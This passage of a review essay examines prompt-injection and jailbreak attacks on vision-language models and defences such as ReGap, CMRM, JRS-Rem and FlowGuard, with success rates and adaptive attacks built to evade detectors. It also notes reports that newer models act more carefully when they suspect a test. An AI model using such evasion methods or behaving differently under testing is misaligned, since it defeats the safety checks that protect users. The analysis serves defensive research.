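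Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, also used false information. They showed four models 100 short clips of operations and other procedures and asked questions such as whether there was bleeding. They put the false statement either in the written prompt or in a video overlay that imitated the output of a detection system.

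| Model | Normal accuracy | False text in prompt | Overlay, first frame only | Overlay, last frame only | Overlay, whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 73% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 57% | 22% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 70% | 21% | 39% | 59% | 16% |

False text in the prompt did about as much damage as an overlay shown for the whole clip. Together with the results of Clusmann and colleagues, this suggests that the weakness comes less from vision than from how readily models rely on the text they are given. The comparison is imperfect because text in the prompt appears to come from the user, so a model's reliance on it is more justified.

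Altering the first frame of a video misled Qwen more than altering the last, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen gives more weight to early frames. But software often passes only a sample of a video's frames to the model, so the model may not have received a single altered frame. Ruling this out would require a record of which frames the model received.

They also conclude that the overlay disturbs perception and doesn't merely override the final decision. In a test on ten clips with visible bleeding, they asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. The overlay made these intermediate assessments worse too. For o4-mini-high, correct assessments of flow fell from 73% to 37%.

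But those assessments are also part of the model's output, and the model had access to the overlay before it wrote the first one. It could have detected the bleeding and still written steps that agreed with the false statement. Selvakumar and colleagues found information in hidden states about sounds that the models' captions left out, and the same could be true of the bleeding here. Researchers could test this on Qwen2.5-VL, which is an open model.

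### Rates from the developers

Developers can run far more attacks than outsiders, and some publish the results in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 measures how often an attacker gets a model to follow an injected instruction in coding, other tool use, screen control and web browsing, but not in voice. Screen control is the most relevant setting because the agent works from screenshots, so planted text reaches it as part of an image.

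The table lists published figures for several Claude models from Jeffrey's *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate*, VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude browser extension, 2025 | not stated | 23.6%; 11.2% with new safeguards | Jeffrey |
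| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, screen control | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, screen control | up to 200 | 78.6%; 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | up to 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | up to 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, browser | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The figures don't show whether screenshots explain the gap between coding and screen control in Opus 4.6, because the two settings also differ in their tasks and tools. It would be much more informative to test the agent with the same planted instruction, once as page text and once in a screenshot, with everything else unchanged. The 0% result in a constrained coding environment also doesn't rule out something like Ghostcommit, where the outcome depended on the coding tool.

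On Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time on average, while 200 attempts succeeded in about four-fifths of cases. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always. Some cases must therefore be much harder to attack than others. The single-attempt average doesn't show this, and an attacker who can keep trying will look for the easy cases.

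The zero for Opus 5 needs similar care. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% could produce no successes. Real attackers also adapt. Anthropic tries to allow for this in its browser tests by using an automated attacker that combines techniques known to work, but people may come up with others. Simon Willison called the 11.2% rate of 2025 "catastrophic", and even a 1% rate could matter with thousands of users.

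Some of these numbers describe a product more than a model. In the tests of Fable 5.1, a safety filter could block a request and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, to answer instead. Anthropic tested it this way because users get the same arrangement, so the rate is useful to customers but shows less about how Fable 5.1 itself handles a planted instruction.

The figures also go out of date within months. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the InkJect report, and that resistance to injection is among the largest gains of Opus 5 over Opus 4.8. By November 2026 the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), these models say more often than other recent Claude models that they suspect they are being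 tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A low injection rate in a test could therefore be partly due to the model being more careful when it suspects a test.

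## Tests of defences that monitor or correct the mixing of modalities

Researchers have designed defences that target how a model mixes pictures and text, in addition to the filters that companies place around their products. Some change the model's training, some correct its hidden states as it runs, and others block requests that produce unusual predictions. All of them made attacks succeed less often in their developers' own tests. How useful those results are depends on whether anyone tried an attack designed to get past the defence, whether current models still have the weakness, and whether harmless but unusual requests still get through.

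### A penalty during training

Yang and colleagues, who linked a larger modality gap to more unsafe answers, developed a training method called ReGap. While the projector learns from captioned pictures in pretraining, ReGap adds a penalty on the distance between the $m$ image vectors that leave the projector and the $n$ word vectors of the caption:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{a=1}^{m} \sum_{b=1}^{n} \lVert f_a^{v} - f_b^{t} \rVert^2$$

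Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the caption, $f_a^v$ is an image vector and $f_b^t$ is a word vector. The penalty starts out much larger than the caption loss and would dominate training without scaling, so the researchers set $\alpha$ to the ratio of the caption loss to the penalty during a warm-up phase and then kept it fixed. If the caption loss is 3 and the average squared distance is 600, $\alpha$ is 0.005. They didn't penalise MIR, their measure of the gap, because it is slow and numerically unstable to compute during training.

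The formula compares every image vector with every word of the caption, so the penalty is smallest when all the image vectors sit at the same point, the average of the caption's word vectors. A patch of sky and a patch of road would then give the language model the same input. The caption loss works against this, because the model needs the differences between patches to predict captions, but some detail would probably still be lost.

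The table shows the share of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Requests | Without ReGap | With ReGap |
|---|---|---|
| HADES, pictures from the web | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| HADES, optimised pictures | 59.1% | 48.0% |
| HADES, generated pictures | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated pictures | 31.4% | 29.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures of keywords | 30.4% | 25.9% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both combined | 36.4% | 36.4% |
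| Requests shown as pictures of text | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Average | 50.4% | 44.8% |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction of "up to 16.3%", which is the percentage-point drop in the first row. The average reduction is 5.6 points. On HADES, the language model alone gave unsafe answers to 26.1% of the written requests, so even in the best case ReGap removed less than half of the increase in unsafe answers that came with the picture.

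The text of HADES requests is openly harmful, while the other rows pair harmless text with a harmful picture. In LLaVA, ReGap did little for the requests with harmless text, which makes sense if a smaller gap mainly helps the model refuse what it already recognises in the text. But the pattern doesn't hold in ShareGPT4V, a similar model, where unsafe answers to requests shown as pictures of text fell from 46.9% to 35.1%.

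The defence reduced ordinary performance only slightly. LLaVA's average score on ten benchmarks fell from 47.1 to 46.5. (The paper prints averages of 49.6 and 48.5, which don't match the scores it lists.) The largest fall, 2.6 points, was on a test of reading text in photographs, where a loss of detail would show up.

ReGap worked better when combined with encoders trained to give altered and clean pictures similar vectors. One such encoder alone lowered the average rate of unsafe answers to 44.2%, and adding ReGap lowered it to 33.5%. That was still above the text-only average of 12.4%, although the paper's introduction says such combinations match the safety of text-only models.

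Penalising the gap in deeper layers worked less well, and doing so during fine-tuning could leave the model unable to give useful answers. A developer therefore has to apply ReGap early in training, and users can't add it to a finished model. Yang and colleagues tested ReGap on three models from 2023. Their tests included optimised pictures but no attack designed to defeat ReGap, and none of the ten benchmarks consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

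### Pulling states back towards text

A finished model can be corrected as it runs. Liu and colleagues, who found that even a blank image made LLaVA less safe, use that blank image to estimate what to remove. Their method, CMRM, runs the model on the text alone and on the text with a blank image, and takes the difference between the last token's states as the effect of having any image at all. It then removes this effect from the state $h$ for the real image:

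$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h(\text{text, image}) + \alpha\,\big[h(\text{text}) - h(\text{text, blank})\big]$$

Take the earlier example, in which the text-only state is (2, 1) and the state with the image is (6, 3). Suppose a blank image would give (5, 2). With $\alpha = 1$, the correction is (2, 1) − (5, 2) = (−3, −1), and the corrected state is (3, 2). (A later formula in the paper has the opposite sign and would push the state further from the text, but the explanation around it matches the version here.)

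On VLSafe, which uses harmless photographs, CMRM cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of unsafe answers from 61.53% to 3.15%. The model's score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell only slightly, from 68.0% to 66.1%.

Two other groups got much weaker results with CMRM. Wei and colleagues found that on HADES it lowered the attack success rate against LLaVA only from 84.9% to 74.5%, while the model's ScienceQA score fell from 64.0% to 45.2%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, CMRM lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 50.4% to 45.2% but raised the rate for requests shown as pictures of text.

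The difference in safety probably comes from the pictures. On VLSafe, a blank image reduces safety nearly as much as the real photograph, so subtracting its effect removes most of the problem. HADES pictures relate to the harmful request, and a blank image can't reproduce that connection. The difference in ScienceQA scores is harder to explain, since both groups used the same benchmark and the same base model. Both retests came from developers of competing methods, who may not have tuned CMRM as carefully as its own developers did.

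*VLM-GUARD* (2025) corrects a multimodal model's internal states using the main directions in which its language model's states differ between harmful and harmless text. It finds these directions by comparing the states for 64 harmful and 64 harmless written questions. It then removes the part of a multimodal state that lies along them, to limit the picture's influence. If the state points towards the harmful side, the method also shifts the state in a way intended to trigger refusal. The success rate of attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 34% to 6% for requests with a blank image attached, and from 72% to 6% for requests that need both picture and text.

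Each of those tests ran only 100 requests on one old model. The paper measures answer quality mainly by perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns the wording a high probability. A fluent refusal also has low perplexity, so a low score doesn't rule out that the model has started to refuse harmless questions.

### Removing only the jailbreak component

JRS-Rem, Wei and colleagues' own defence, tries to keep more of what the picture contributes. Just before the model writes its first word, it measures the image's shift $s$ along the jailbreak direction $d$, from refusal towards compliance, at each layer. If the shift is more than 0.2 of the length of the whole movement caused by the image, JRS-Rem subtracts it:

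$$\hat{h} = h - s\,d \qquad \text{if} \quad \frac{s}{\lVert h - h_{\text{text}} \rVert} > 0.2$$

In the earlier example, the shift of 4 gave a ratio of 0.89, which is above the threshold, so JRS-Rem applies the correction. Subtracting 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2) from (6, 3) leaves (3.6, −0.2). This removes the shift along the jailbreak direction and keeps the part of the image's effect that is perpendicular to it. Ordinary pictures usually give ratios well below the threshold, so JRS-Rem makes no correction for them.

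The table shows Wei and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The HADES pictures combine a generated scene with harmful keywords.

| Defence | Attack success, openly harmful | Attack success, disguised | ScienceQA | MM-Vet (mixed visual tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 67.0% | 64.0 | 32.1 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 29.0% | 35.2% | 39.5 | 27.3 |
| Caption instead of picture | 31.6% | 44.1% | 57.8 | 30.1 |
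| Zou and colleagues' correction | 72.9% | 60.4% | 64.1 | 30.0 |
| CMRM | 74.5% | 52.6% | 45.2 | 15.3 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 35.3% | 64.0 | 31.6 |

JRS-Rem gave the best protection against openly harmful requests, with almost no downside. Removing a random component of the same size instead left the attack success rate at 84.2%, so the choice of direction matters. The researchers estimated the direction from only 50 refused and 50 successful HADES requests. Directions estimated from two other collections worked almost as well, so the method doesn't depend on HADES data.

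Disguised requests were harder to block, and about a third still succeeded against LLaVA. If LLaVA doesn't detect the harm in a picture, removing an obstacle to refusal won't help much. But JRS-Rem reduced the success rate to 9.2% and 3.6% in the other two models tested on these requests, so weak detection may be a problem specific to LLaVA.

Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access to the defended model, the jailbreak directions and the threshold. The attacker optimised a single patch to appear on 100 HADES pictures, trying to get harmful answers while keeping the shift small enough to avoid the correction. The defence reduced the success rate of an ordinary version of this attack from 79% to 12%. Three versions designed to evade the defence succeeded 14%, 6% and 12% of the time.

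This is a better test than most such defences have had. But 14 and 12 successes out of 100 are too close to tell apart, and an attack with full knowledge should eventually do at least as well as one without it. The lower results suggest that the optimisation hadn't found the best patch. An attacker could also optimise a separate patch for each request, or try to make the model comply without using the jailbreak direction. The 14% success rate against JRS-Rem comes from one search, so other attacks may exceed it.

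Attacks succeed less often on newer models, so JRS-Rem has less to fix. With the same kind of HADES picture, it lowered the attack success rate from 11.1% to 2.0% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 2.4% to 0.9% on Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL, the newest model, gained the least in safety, and its ScienceQA score fell from 86.8 to 85.3, a slightly larger drop than LLaVA's.

The tests of ordinary performance don't include harmless requests that sound harmful, such as the questions that several commercial models now refuse more often when a blank image is attached. JRS-Rem couldn't correct these extra refusals, because it only removes shifts towards compliance. It also needs access to hidden states, so a company can build it into its own model, but customers who use that model over the internet can't add it themselves. It doesn't defend against text-only jailbreaks.

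### Comparing three predictions

FlowGuard tries to detect an attack before the model answers, without changing anything inside the model. It compares what the model predicts from the text alone, from the image alone and from both together. In *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) expect these predictions to be consistent for harmless requests and to conflict under attack. The image-only run still needs some text, so it uses the neutral prompt "Describe this image".

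Each run gives a probability for every possible first word of the answer. If $P_t$, $P_v$ and $P_{tv}$ are the predictions from text, image and both, FlowGuard calculates four numbers:

$$U_v = D(P_{tv} \,\|\, P_t), \qquad U_t = D(P_{tv} \,\|\, P_v)$$

$$R = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(P_t, P_v), \qquad S = \frac{H(P_t) + H(P_v)}{2} - H(P_{tv})$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the first prediction gives high probability to words that are unlikely under the second. $U_v$ therefore measures how much the image changes the prediction from text, and $U_t$ how much the text changes the prediction from the image. JSD is a related measure that runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no word in common. $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty of a prediction in bits, so $S$ is positive when the prediction from both inputs is less uncertain than the average of the predictions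 from each input alone.

Suppose only four first words are possible.

| Run | "cat" | "dog" | "car" | "tree" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Image alone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

Here $U_v$ is 2 bits, $U_t$ is 1 bit, $R$ is 0.69 and $S$ is 1.5 bits. The names come from partial information decomposition, but FlowGuard doesn't compute that decomposition. It also doesn't use hidden states, despite the word "internal" in the paper's title. A success therefore shows only that the way the model combines its inputs leaves traces in the first predicted word, not where or how it combines them.

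The researchers computed these four numbers for 10,000 ordinary questions about photographs to learn what is normal, although about 2,000 would have been enough. They fitted an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if a few splits isolate it. This method uses no attacks in training. A detector trained on known attacks did better than the isolation forest on those attacks but much worse on new ones.

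On one benchmark, FlowGuard reduced the success rates of three attacks that combine picture and text on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 87–96% to 8.4–9.1%. The reported reduction "from over 90% to under 15%" compares different attacks. The first figure is for the strongest attacks without the defence, and the second is for the attack that succeeded most often with it, a text-only attack that had a 58.4% success rate without FlowGuard. Results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-4B were similar.

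Yeon and colleagues also tested FlowGuard on GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model for which users can see only the 20 most likely words and their probabilities. The average attack success rate with FlowGuard was 10.4%, with a high of 15.5% for one text-only attack. They give no rate without the defence, so FlowGuard's effect on this model is unknown. None of the models in these tests dates from 2026.

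Llama Guard 4, a conventional filter trained to recognise unsafe content, did better than FlowGuard against the text-only attacks on that benchmark. On VLSU, a collection that includes requests whose harm arises from combining picture and text, an attack that altered both succeeded 28.4% of the time with Llama Guard 4 and 8.4% with FlowGuard. Using both defences would make sense, since their weaknesses differ.

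### What FlowGuard blocks by mistake

FlowGuard has had the most relevant tests on harmless inputs. One used photographs taken by blind people, many blurred or badly framed, and another used harmless questions with sensitive wording.

| Harmless questions | Accuracy without FlowGuard | With FlowGuard | With Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 79.4% | 77.1% | 78.9% |
| Photographs by blind people | 56.2% | 53.8% | 55.1% |
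| Sensitive wording | 82.1% | 79.5% | 74.8% |

The average loss is 2.4 points. The reported false-alarm rate is also 2.4%, but the rate for blurred photographs is probably higher. If FlowGuard is equally likely to block a question whether the model would get it right or wrong, a fall in accuracy from 56.2% to 53.8% means it blocks about 4.3% of questions. That is a real burden for a blind person who uses such a system many times a day.

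These questions mostly have short answers, like the ones FlowGuard learned from. A request for a poem about a photograph or a summary of an invoice could produce quite different first words and look unusual for that reason alone. The utility results also leave out the harmless half of VLSU, which would test more directly whether FlowGuard can tell a harmful combination of picture and text from a harmless one.

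### An attacker who knows about FlowGuard

Yeon and colleagues gave an attacker access to the model and the four numbers, but not to a version of the detector that the attacker could optimise against directly. The attacker tried to get a harmful answer while keeping the numbers close to their average for harmless inputs. The table shows the results as the attacker put more weight on staying close to that average. The success rates are measured before FlowGuard blocks anything.

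| Weight on looking normal | Attack success | Separation from harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.962 |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.918 |
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.781 |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.518 |

Separation is the chance that a random attack looks more unusual than a random harmless input, so 0.5 means the detector can't distinguish them. The researchers conclude that an attacker can evade detection or succeed, but not both. The first and last rows of the table support this, but the third row is less reassuring for defenders.

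At the standard threshold, FlowGuard flags 2.4% of harmless inputs, so every attack it catches looks more unusual than at least 97.6% of them. If it caught more than 80% of the attacks in the third row, the separation would have to be above 0.80 × 0.976 = 0.781. At least a fifth of those attacks therefore get past the detector, assuming both figures used the same harmless inputs. The paper doesn't report how many of these also produce a harmful answer. If success were equally common among them, at least 8% of attempts would succeed, and an attacker can try more than once.

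In a second test, the researchers optimised the picture and the text separately to make the model begin its answer with the same words of agreement. The attack succeeded 86.4% of the time without FlowGuard and 11.2% with it. The picture and the text matched on the most likely first word but not on the less likely ones, and $S$ was −0.31, compared with an average of +0.42 on harmless inputs.

FlowGuard also checks only the first word by default. Checking three words caught 2.1% of the attacks that the first-word check had missed, but increased the delay from 1.3 to 3.9 seconds. An attack designed to start harmlessly and turn harmful later could evade a first-word check, and none of these tests included such an attack.

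The table puts the answers for the five defences side by side.

| Defence | Attacker who knows the defence | Newest models tested | Harmless but unusual inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGap | no | LLaVA-1.5, ShareGPT4V | no |
| CMRM | no | LLaVA-1.5, ShareGPT4V | no |
| VLM-Guard | no | LLaVA-1.5 | no |
| JRS-Rem | yes, 100 requests on one model | Qwen3-VL-8B | no |
| FlowGuard | yes, partly successful | GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma-3 | blurred photographs, sensitive wording |

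Success rates can't be compared across these studies. Yeon and colleagues found that undefended LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL complied with a similar share of plain harmful requests on MM-SafetyBench, 38.2% and 39.5%. Wei and colleagues measured 81.4% and 17.4% on requests from the same benchmark, but used different pictures and a different way of judging answers.

### Limits outside the model

Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, argue that defences of this kind have a built-in weakness and that limits on what a system can do will hold up better. *SoK* stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security. The argument borrows a formula for how much information a noisy channel can carry:

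$$C = B \log_2(1 + \gamma)$$

For Sun and colleagues, $C$ is the capacity for harm, $\gamma$ is the strength of the attack relative to the noise, and $B$ is the bandwidth, by which they mean the range of actions and information flows that the system permits. Defences inside the model lower $\gamma$. Limits on the system, such as forbidding an agent to send files, lower $B$. The effect of a small change in each is

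$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \gamma} = \frac{B}{(1+\gamma)\ln 2}, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial B} = \log_2(1+\gamma)$$

As attacks grow stronger, the first expression shrinks towards zero and the second grows. With $B = 1$ and $\gamma = 1023$, the capacity for harm is 10. Halving $\gamma$ lowers it only to about 9, while halving $B$ lowers it to 5. If the system permits no harmful action, $B$ is zero, so the capacity for harm is zero however strong the attack is.

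I don't think the formula proves this, because its shape already contains the conclusion. Nobody has measured harm and found that it follows this curve, and halving $\gamma$ may be much cheaper than halving what a system is allowed to do. The diminishing returns also depend on how one counts. Halving a large $\gamma$ always takes about $B$ off the total, whether the attack is strong or very strong, so the benefit becomes a smaller share without disappearing. (The paper also uses $B$ in two ways. In the proof, defences reduce it, but in the tables they increase it, because there it stands for legitimate traffic.)

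The practical idea is sounder than the mathematics. Ghostcommit would have failed if the coding agent had lacked access to the project's secrets, however the model processed the picture. Restricting access doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so an attacker can't get around it with a cleverer picture. Sun and colleagues recommend dividing a system into parts with few privileges and narrow connections, so that a misled part can't do much damage elsewhere.

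Sun and colleagues' experiments mostly test defences that judge content, rather than ones that monitor or correct how modalities mix. Against altered pictures that cause jailbreaks, combining image clean-up with a safety filter cut attack success to 2.5% or less. For requests written inside pictures, extracting the text and adding the filter cut it to about 8%. Sun and colleagues count the filter as a system-level defence, but it works by judging the model's answer. Their defences against prompt injection also judge content.

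| Defence against prompt injection | Result |
|---|---|
| Language model as a filter | almost no attacks succeed, 69% false alarms |
| Counting the tasks in the input | almost no attacks succeed, 33% false alarms |
| Checking whether the model still follows a known instruction | up to 20% of combined attacks succeed |
| Detector fine-tuned for this purpose | no attacks succeed, 1% false alarms |

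The last result is very good, but it comes from a trained detector, which an attacker can try to fool just as they can the model. The experiments used a fixed list of attacks, so they don't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who adapts to it. They provide good evidence for adding filters around a model but hardly any about limiting its actions.

The main objection to relying on such limits is that they can't distinguish harmful content from harmless content. In an ordinary jailbreak, the harm is in the answer, and a chatbot must be allowed to answer. Permissions can't separate an explanation of how a lock works from instructions for a burglary, because both are text sent to the user. They also can't separate a correct diagnosis from a false one that a model copies from a label on a medical image. Agents have this problem too. In DeepKeep's demonstration, the developer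 had asked the model to write code for a website, and the model included a login for the attacker in that code.

Limits on actions therefore suit harms that need a particular ability, such as sending data, making payments or deleting files. When the harm is in the content, someone or something still has to understand the picture and the text together. FlowGuard and JRS-Rem try to make that joint understanding safer. As a last resort, Sun and colleagues propose shutting a system down permanently once the share of malicious answers among recent high-risk requests passes a threshold. This also requires judging content, because the system has to recognise malicious answers to count them. An attacker could also trigger the shutdown to put the service out of action.
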